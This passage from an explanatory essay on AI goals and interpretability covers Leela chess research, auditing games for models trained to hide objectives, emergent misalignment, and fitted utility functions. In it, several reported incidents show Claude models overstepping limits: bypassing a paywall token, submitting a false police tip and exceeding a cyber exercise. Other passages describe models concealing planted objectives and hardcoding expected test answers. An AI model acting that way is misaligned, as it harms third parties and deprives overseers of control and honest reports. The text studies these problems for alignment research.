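In 87.3% of these puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, meaning the player falls behind in material at some point. In 68.3%, the network instead chooses a quiet move. The 87.3% figure is partly due to the filters, which favour puzzles with sacrifices. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, which allows a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solves.

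### Whether look-ahead still works

An early layer can rank the right move first for a poor reason. In the example, the queen's capture on f1 already ranked first after the first layer, when the network had barely begun to combine information from different squares. Early layers often rank captures highly, and this one happened to win.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large influence, and they detected its effect in 85.9% of the puzzles they tested this way. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example, blocking the single connection from the third move's square to the first move's square reduced the probability of the queen's capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the small probability left in the output depended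 largely on look-ahead.

These tests show that information about the winning line is usually present. To test whether the network needed it to choose the right move, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was detectable and the right move still ranked first after 14 layers. Blocking the connection removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they blocked all of the head's other connections. Blocking a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, since the information may also travel by other routes, and they do not show how many of the remaining solutions came from simpler heuristics.

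In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranks first until the last step, which processes each square separately after the final attention heads. Looking ahead is therefore at least partly separate from choosing a move.

### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. They measured safety with formulas from an old version of Stockfish, which score features of a position such as each king's safety and each side's threats. They calculated how much each layer's preferred moves changed these scores in 10,000 positions from ordinary games between computers. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

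To test whether this shift caused the network to forget the puzzle solutions, the researchers calculated which change to the activations would make it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change after the fourteenth layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the edit. Random edits had much less effect.

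With the same edit, the network solved 519 puzzles in the general set that it had previously missed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Its share of solved puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%. The edited network isn't necessarily a better player, because puzzles tend to reward bold moves, and most sacrifices in an ordinary game are mistakes.

With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had preferred the right move, so the edit does more than stop the last layers from discarding solutions. It may make the network play more boldly in general, which would help in puzzles whether or not the network had already found the answer.

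"Safe play" is also only an approximate label. Nearly all the solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so the edit might just favour such moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that a feature's association with these moves explained part of its effect, but three of the four safety features worked better than this association predicted. They did not work out how the network implements the preference. They also tested its causes in only one network, although forgotten puzzles occur in other versions of Leela.

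Lin and colleagues found a similar failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, slightly less than it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers disabled a single feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability of checkmate rose to 90.6%. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. They tested only one position, but their method was quite different from that of Sandmann and colleagues.

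### The value output and the policy output

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy output ranks highest. The network might therefore appear to detect its own mistakes.

However, this comparison requires running the network again on the positions after the two moves. On the original position, the policy and value outputs largely agree. The value output gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. In the example with the queen, it rises from 1.4% to 99.8%. The network gives a high winning chance once the move has been made, but the policy output has to choose a move before then.

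Like other value functions, the value output depends on how the network would play as well as on the goal. For the forgotten puzzles, averaging the estimated winning chances after each legal move, weighted by the policy output's probabilities, gives 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The value output is low in these positions partly because the policy output gives the winning move a low probability.

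The full engine can correct the mistake because its search runs the network on the later positions. The table shows how often the engine plays the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles for different limits on the number of positions its search can examine. The last column uses move probabilities read out after the fourteenth layer instead of the usual output.

| Positions examined | Usual output | Output after layer 14 |
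|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The usual output starts at zero because the network, by definition, gets these puzzles wrong without search. The network gives the winning move a low probability, so the search is slower to explore that move.

### What "win the game" leaves out

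"Win the game" is a short and mostly accurate statement of the network's goal. Someone who relied on it would expect the network to choose the winning moves it can find, and the network solves 88.6% of the puzzles in the general set. But they would have no reason to expect that it sometimes rejects a forced checkmate that its earlier layers had ranked higher than the move it plays.

Adding "but avoid risky moves" to the stated goal makes it only slightly better as a description of the network's behaviour. The steering experiment implies that about 450 of the 10,000 general puzzles are forgotten, meaning that a layer finds the right move but the network then discards it. Among the puzzles that at least one layer solves, the network forgets roughly 10% of those that involve a sacrifice and 3% of the others. An observer who knows about the preference can therefore identify positions where the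 network is about three times as likely to discard the right move. But the network still plays the winning sacrifice in about nine out of ten of these positions, so a more accurate description would have to specify when it avoids risk.

### An error of skill or a second goal

One could reply that the network has only one goal and sometimes pursues it badly. People who want to win at chess also overlook sacrifices, and we don't conclude that they want something else. In the description-length inequality, the preference for safe moves would then count as part of the planner.

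Sandmann and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the training measure favours the safe move. They ran the search used in training on every forgotten puzzle to see what the policy output would have learned to predict. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

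The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the network rather than its training objective. They suggest that caution works well in most training positions and carries over to rare ones where it is wrong. The last layer does help overall. On a separate set of puzzles that the complete network solves, reading out the move after 14 layers gave the solution to only 76.7%.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the preference is a second goal, because a network with a second goal would also depart from its training target. The mouse that ran to the corner of the maze also failed to do what earned the most reward. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, we can't tell from the moves alone whether a player wants only to win but underestimates the value of sacrifices, or also wants to avoid sacrifices.

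Other findings support the first account. In 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, which removes every danger to the player. A player who wanted safety and foresaw the checkmate would choose that line. In the example, the value output gives Black a 98.9% chance of losing after the queen's quiet retreat, so the cautious move isn't safe. The preference seems to depend on how a move looks rather than where it leads, much as a rat's habit is triggered by the sight of the lever.

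A second goal of avoiding sacrifices would also have to be oddly inconsistent. It would have to outweigh winning when the network passes up a forced win, yet the network plays most of the winning sacrifices it meets. A simpler explanation is that the network misevaluates some of these sacrifices.

The effect of extra search also supports this, though less strongly than it may seem. More computation nearly eliminates the preference, as one would expect if the preference were an error. But the search is a separate program that ranks wins above losses and scores checkmates exactly, so it supplies part of the goal itself. The result shows that the value output mostly lacks the preference, and shows less about what the policy output would do with more computation.

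A more direct test would use positions where only a sacrifice leads to safety, for example by forcing a draw when the player would otherwise lose. A network whose goal was safety would make the sacrifice, and would probably find it more often than an equally difficult sacrifice that wins, whereas a network that was merely biased against sacrifices would tend to miss both.

This suggests that a systematic error should count as part of an agent's goal if the agent reaches the same kind of outcome by different means, gives up other things to get it, and pursues it more effectively when it has more time to think. On present evidence, Leela's caution doesn't meet this standard and is better described as a flaw in its planner.

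The distinction affects how to correct the behaviour. Better search largely fixes a planner that misjudges some moves, but it would make an agent with a second goal better at achieving that goal. In either case, an overseer has to know about the preference. Someone who correctly identified the network's goal as winning, and found the look-ahead that had worked out the checkmate, would still have wrongly expected the network to play it.

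## Language models trained to have a hidden objective

The researchers who studied Leela already knew that its training rewarded winning. Investigators may not know a language model's goal, because its training rewards many different kinds of answer and the model might pick up a goal that its developers neither chose nor noticed. If that goal is simpler than the behaviour it produces, investigators should be able to state it without first listing everything the model does. Researchers test this with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a particular objective and hide it, and other teams try to find it.

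### Fifty-two invented biases

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to give answers that reward models would score highly. A *reward model* is a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train language models. A language model can get high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model's predictions instead of being helpful.

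*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how training gave the model this objective. The model first learned from documents about an invented paper by an Oxford research group. The invented paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

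In the description-length inequality, the goal fits in one sentence and the list of preferences is part of the world model. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to act on the other five preferences. Marks and colleagues found that their model did, which suggests it had learned something more like a goal combined with a set of beliefs. But its training data described all 52 preferences, so this doesn't show that it could discover new ways to score well with a reward model.

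### What the human teams could see

Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

Some of the successful teams used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Investigators label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The teams also tried to get the model to reveal its objective in its output. One way is to have it write the user's next message instead of its own, because it has learned to conceal the objective only when it writes as the assistant.

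Searching the training data was crucial because it contained the documents about the Oxford paper, so anyone who searched for "reward model" could find the preferences written out in English. The teams were largely finding the text that the objective came from. That is a sensible way to run an audit, but it gives less evidence about whether anyone can read a goal from the network itself.

### Automated auditors

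A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

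The agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, and failed when the autoencoder was trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

They tried to remove this dependence with a *natural language autoencoder*, which translates activations into English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first takes a single set of activations and writes a few short passages. The second reads only those passages and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about the activations.

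The table shows how often each kind of auditor found the objective. The automated audits of 2025 and 2026 used different AI models as investigators, so their rates are not directly comparable.

| Auditor | Training data available | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams with the weights | Yes | All three |
| One human team, conversation only | No | No |
| One agent, 2025 | Yes | 13% of runs |
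| Many agents with pooled findings, 2025 | Yes | 42% of runs |
| One agent with activations translated into text, 2026 | No | 12–15% of runs |
| One agent with other tools, 2026 | No | Under 3% of runs |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same research. They are the best evidence from these audits that an investigator can identify an objective without cataloguing behaviour. In a typical successful run, the agent noticed one oddity, such as chocolate in a recipe, and translated the activations behind it into text that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. Sometimes the text named the Oxford study even when the researchers had only asked a general question, such as what the model's hidden goal was. The tool helped the agents connect odd behaviours they had already seen to a common cause, but it did not significantly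 increase the number they found.

The result depended on where in the network the researchers looked. A translator trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced terms about reward models. Another, trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through, mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connects them, so someone who had examined only that layer would have missed the objective.

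There are two reasons for caution about the successes. The translator began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the Oxford documents, and some of what it wrote may have come from those weights instead of from the activations. The scoring also counted a report as correct if it established that the model contained the information that its behaviours were documented biases of reward models. A model trained on descriptions of the biases that never learned to exploit them might contain the same information. The maze network raised the same difficulty, since channel 55 encoded the cheese's location but did not show that the mouse's goal was to reach it.

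### Fifty-six models with something to hide

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader basis for judging a method than a single model does. It contains 56 models, all built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours each planted in four ways. Some of the behaviours, such as trying to make users emotionally attached, resemble objectives, while others, such as growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, are closer to mannerisms.

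Half the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and the other half from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the models to imitate answers that did not reveal it, and a stricter one also penalised answers that did.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of them.

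| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or edited activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

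Part of the problem was that the agents didn't use the evidence well. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes a test by including the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which were a useful clue, but the agents couldn't form the right hypothesis from them. They asked general questions about puzzles and never checked whether the model's code included the expected answers. A readable goal is therefore of limited use if it comes in fragments that only someone who already suspects the goal would recognise.

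It may be easier to train a model to report on itself. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) taught models to admit factual errors when questioned, and they then also admitted to hidden objectives in long tasks that involved tools. On a scale where 1 means perfect detection, their admissions scored 0.98 on average, compared with 0 for models without this training. However, the task instructions had included those objectives and an order to conceal them, so the models could find them in their input. Models may find it harder to report an objective that exists only in their weights.

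### False alarms

An auditor's success rate means little without its rate of false accusations, because an auditor that accused every model of hiding something would catch every model that was. In *AuditBench*, the agent submits ten guesses and succeeds if one of them is right, with no penalty for wrong guesses. In a real audit, nobody would know which guess to believe, so someone would have to check them all.

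Some tools also produce false evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Bricken and colleagues built a separate agent to search widely for bad behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but did so by producing many suspicious conversations for a person to review.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and accused neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly accused 30% of harmless models would still clear both about half the time. The saboteurs had also not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

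### Objectives that began as sentences

The planted objective in all these games was a short sentence before anyone trained it into a model, and this limitation matters more for the present question than any success rate. The researchers needed that sentence to generate the training data and to judge whether an auditor had found the objective. They could not have used an objective with no short statement, because no report could count as correct.

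The games therefore test whether an auditor can find a one-sentence statement of a model's objective when one exists. They cannot show how often the aims that arise in ordinary training can be stated that briefly. If a model ended up with something like the mouse's mixture of cheese and corner, spread over thousands of situations, an auditor might fail because the tools were poor or because no short description existed, and the audit would look the same either way.

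*AuditBench* gives some idea of how much the written form helps. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training. This comparison changes both kinds of training at once, but the best tool's gains were also concentrated in the models trained on documents, however they had been trained not to confess. That tool prompts the model to continue a piece of text, which suits a model trained on 40,000 descriptions of its own behaviour. Even the demonstrations came from another model following a written description.

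Sheshadri and colleagues add that brief extra training on one behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A goal that formed gradually during the main training might be spread much more widely across them.

A little evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into text, the text repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model answered and before any obvious cue. This led them to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The puzzling behaviour had a short explanation that no one had written down beforehand, but it explained a malfunction and doesn't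 show whether the model's broader aims can be stated as briefly.

### Wide misbehaviour from a small change

Other research measures how much of a model has to change before its general disposition does. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, whereas the original model almost never gave a misaligned answer. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security.

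Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a cleaner version in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They also found that a very small change to the weights is enough to cause this misalignment.

The change is a *rank-one adapter*. It measures how strongly the input to part of one layer matches a certain pattern, then adds a fixed direction to the layer's output in proportion to the match. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the pattern takes 13,824 numbers and the direction takes 5,120. Together, these 18,944 numbers alter a grid of about 71 million weights, and they fit in 38 kilobytes, compared with 28 gigabytes for the model. Misaligned answers were rarer with a single adapter than with the larger changes,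 but still common.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used nine such adapters, with about 170,000 numbers in total. They computed a direction from the average difference between the activations behind misaligned and ordinary answers. Removing this direction from the activations of other models greatly reduced their misalignment, even when those models had been trained on different data with much larger adapters, which suggests that the various kinds of bad advice had caused similar internal changes.

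In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad data and found a feature that responds to morally dubious characters in text. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

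### Why a compact change is not a compact goal

A 38-kilobyte adapter, or even a single direction, can specify a malicious goal only in combination with the other 28 gigabytes of the model. The adapter's size is close to K(new policy | old model), the information needed to get from the old behaviour to the new. The old model's training data included a great deal of fiction, argument and abuse, and the model could already imitate a villain. The adapter only had to make that imitation more likely, much as Carlsmith's pointer can pick out a complicated concept in 20 bits once the concept exists.

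A change can also be compact in an agent with no separate goal. For example, the courier robot that carries only a finished list of 100 doors would act differently in every room if someone added one instruction to go the opposite way from each listed direction. But neither the list nor the new instruction names a destination, and an inspector could not use the instruction to send the robot to room 12.

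These experiments also don't show that the misaligned models were pursuing an outcome. Most of their answers remained ordinary, and the bad ones ranged from dangerous advice to praise for dictators. To count as having a goal by the standard applied to Leela's caution, a model would have to reach the same kind of result by different means and do so more effectively with more time to think, and a model could tend to talk like a villain without meeting that standard.

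An overseer can still use these findings. If a broad change in disposition often follows a single direction, a monitor can watch that direction, and developers who kept a copy of the model from before the change can compare the two versions to see what changed. *AuditBench* cites work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared activations before and after training, and inferred the subject of the training data significantly better than agents that only questioned the model. This approach needs an earlier model to compare with, and if an aim developed along with the model's abilities, no earlier version has those abilities without the aim.

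### Translations that may be wrong

Translating activations into text comes closest to giving the overseer what they want, a plain-English statement of the goal, but the text is easy to trust too much. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing the activations well from the text shows only that the text identifies them, which it could do while describing them wrongly. A library's shelf mark similarly leads to exactly one book without revealing what the book is about.

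Šekrst and Geld extend their objection to experiments that edit the text. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but given a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translated text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the text had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might instead represent the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, and that the edit would have the same effect in either case.

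The text contains errors, including invented quotations from the model's input, and the rate of such errors did not fall as training continued. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can look up. Errors about the model's aims are much harder to catch because there is usually no way to look up the aims. The planted objective is an exception, which is why the auditing game remains a useful test despite being artificial.

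It is also impractical to translate every step of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens (words or parts of words), because the tool writes about 500 tokens for each set of activations.

### Tools for reading objectives at the end of 2026

The teams that build these tools have largely stopped trying to explain whole networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, which proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translation into text is easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team does not consider it reliable enough to be a main defence. The need for these tools is growing because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Google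 DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Cammarata is more optimistic about mechanisms. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. On this account, an early image network looked hopelessly tangled because of flaws in its design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% do in a version with ordinary later improvements.

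If that holds for language models, tracing how a model arrives at an action should become much easier. Even then, the goal may not be located in any one neuron or small group of neurons. Many of the Sokoban network's channels have clear individual meanings, but the rule that boxes belong on targets is implicit in the weights that connect them.

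## Language models that take their goals from a prompt

Auditors look for aims that training has left in a language model's weights, but in everyday use most of a model's goals come from its users' prompts. The same model will translate a contract, repair a program or plan a holiday, depending on a line or two of text. This is the strongest everyday evidence that a capable agent can consist of a short goal and a general planner. A language model can be given almost any task that someone can describe, whereas the maze-solving network could be given only a new target position and the Sokoban network only a new set of target squares.

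### An instruction as a goal slot

Suppose a user writes, "Find out why the login test fails and fix the program so that it passes." The instruction is about 70 characters long. To carry it out, the model may read dozens of files, try several repairs and run the test after each one. If the user instead asks the model to translate the program's comments into French, nearly all its actions will be different, but its weights will be the same.

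In the description-length inequality, the weights supply the planner and most of the world model. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, two billion times the size of the instruction. Someone who already has the weights and the program's files needs very little extra information to specify how the model will act, apart from the randomness in its word choice.

People can set a goal in the prompt without interpretability tools, which they would need to use the slot Wentworth hoped to find inside the network. But it is unclear whether an instruction replaces the model's goal or only informs it. A courier who reads "room 57" on a parcel still wants to do their job, and learns from the label what the job requires today. A model might similarly have a standing goal, such as doing what users ask or producing answers that graders would reward. The instruction would then set the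 goal of an inner search, while the outermost call, which has the standing goal, would remain in the weights.

On most tasks, both accounts predict the same behaviour. They differ when an instruction leaves something out or conflicts with something the model learned in training. A model that will fix almost any program may still refuse to write a virus, so the instruction can't be its whole goal.

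### What the instruction leaves out

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what can happen when an instruction leaves something out. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

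In one case, Claude obtained vote counts from the state of Georgia. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, explains that the model requested a token for a dashboard whose data normally costs money, and that no human had authorised this. "Get the vote counts" would have been a correct statement of the model's goal, but an overseer could not have predicted from it that the model would try to get around the fee.

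According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The model used a form to submit a tip, in which it claimed to have seen someone matching the description, Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports. The instruction, read literally, allowed this. Nobody had thought to rule it out in writing, but a person given the same instruction would have known not to do it.

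The UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

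A model might behave this way because it falsely believes it is in a simulation, with no real victims. In September, Anthropic had tested this explanation on an earlier set of incidents by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. The company also found that the models in those incidents pursued only the exercises they had been given.

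So the instruction correctly stated the models' goal, but it did not determine how far they would go to achieve it. That depended on dispositions in the weights, which stay the same from one task to the next. If those dispositions also had a short description, an overseer could read it once and then check only each new instruction.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a description in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked each model which of two it would prefer. They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

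They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For example, if x is worth one unit more than y and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

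When the researchers tested the utilities on pairs they had not used for fitting, the utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced one in under 1%.

The fitted function does compress the model's choices to some extent, since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs and the function summarises the choices between them in 1,000 numbers. But it still needs two numbers for every outcome, like the diner's million scores for a million dishes. An overseer who wanted to know how the model values a new outcome would have to ask it more questions.

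Some results suggest a shorter rule. When outcomes differed only in quantity, such as the number of lives saved in a given country, a curve of the form a·ln(N) + b often fitted the utilities very well, so two numbers, a and b, covered every quantity N. Probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as it processed the description, and in larger models they were nearly as accurate as the full fit. A probe also works for new outcomes, but it relies on the whole model to interpret the description.

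Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models valued some outcomes only as steps towards others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final states and the probability of each starting state leading to each final state. In larger models, the utilities of all four states came closer to what a reward on the final states alone would produce. The fit was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. If this pattern holds generally, an overseer could drop many of the 500 entries, because they would follow from a shorter list of rewards and the world model.

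The developers would not have written down some of the fitted values. GPT-4o's choices implied a trade-off of about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though when someone asks the model directly, its answer may be that it has no such preference.

Even these utilities depend on the prompt. When the researchers added a single line such as "You are Joe Biden", the model's choices changed to suit the person named. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who have similar views, had a correlation of 0.98, whereas those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The utilities measured without such a line may therefore belong to the character that the model plays by default. They are still worth knowing, since most users talk to that character.

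### Sensitivity to wording and format

Mazeika and colleagues changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels of their questions and found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same. They also found that models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because treating such answers as ties improved the fit.

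Other studies found larger effects of format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave models survey questions about values and found that their answers varied greatly when the scale was reversed or when the models had to give an option's text instead of its label. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured how training on different mixtures of opinions changed a model's agreement with various statements. Reversing the order of the answers usually reversed the direction of the measured change. The order also affected other instruction-trained models. An overseer who used only one order could have concluded that training had pushed the model's values the wrong way.

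These studies used graded survey answers, while Mazeika and colleagues used choices between two outcomes, presented in both orders, so the findings don't directly contradict each other. Averaging over orders removes a bias towards one position, but it can't show that the remaining preferences would hold in another format. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter test with money. If a model's answers value one offer at $50 and another at $30, they should put the compensation for accepting the second instead of the first at $20. The paper reports that the models' judgments are not self-consistent.

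In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. A model that prefers a new library to a new stadium, for example, should also prefer a better library to the same stadium. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and made three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They had models choose between each of the seven versions, including the original, and 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed the test for an alternative if it never chose a better version over that alternative less often than a worse one.

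On average, the models passed 59.5% of the time. They could identify the better version, picking it in 97.3% of direct comparisons. Larger models did not reliably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.1%. Letting these models reason first raised their pass rates to 58.6% and 74.3%.

The test has two weaknesses. A model that ignored the differences between versions would always pass, and the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, responded rather little to them. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a model whose preferences rose quite smoothly overall. The researchers read its preferences from exact probabilities instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip probably counted as a failure. In nearly all the sets of seven, knowing how good a version was helped to predict the model's choices.

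A fitted utility function therefore seems to describe the broad direction of a model's choices better than their detailed ranking. How well it describes them also depends on the subject. The models passed most often on outcomes about life and species, and least often on personal freedom and religion. An overseer with a short list of a model's values might be able to predict that it will choose saving lives over receiving a kayak, but not how it will choose between two policies on religious freedom.

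### Preferences that do not affect the work

A utility function could fit a model's answers perfectly and still be unrelated to what the model tries to achieve. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

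Other AI models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the promises. The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first condition, excluding ties.

| First condition | Second condition | First entry preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt urges the model to do its best | No such encouragement | 76.8% |
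| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | The prompt mentions no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse entries and that the judges could tell the difference.

Promises of harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the entries, so the models did not ignore what winning would lead to. This counts against the objections that a good professional works equally hard whoever benefits and that the models did not believe in the sponsor. The models seem to have learned a general reluctance to help with harm, while the finer ranking of outcomes had no detectable effect on their work.

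The utility function is a compact summary of how a model answers one kind of question. An overseer who took it for the model's goal would have made wrong predictions about these tasks. Knowing whether the prompt included a sentence of encouragement was far more informative about how the model would behave on them.

### Consistent and random errors

When a model fails to do what its instruction asks, the cause might be a different goal or just unreliable execution. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), researchers tried to separate the two by running the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30. They split its average error into two parts:

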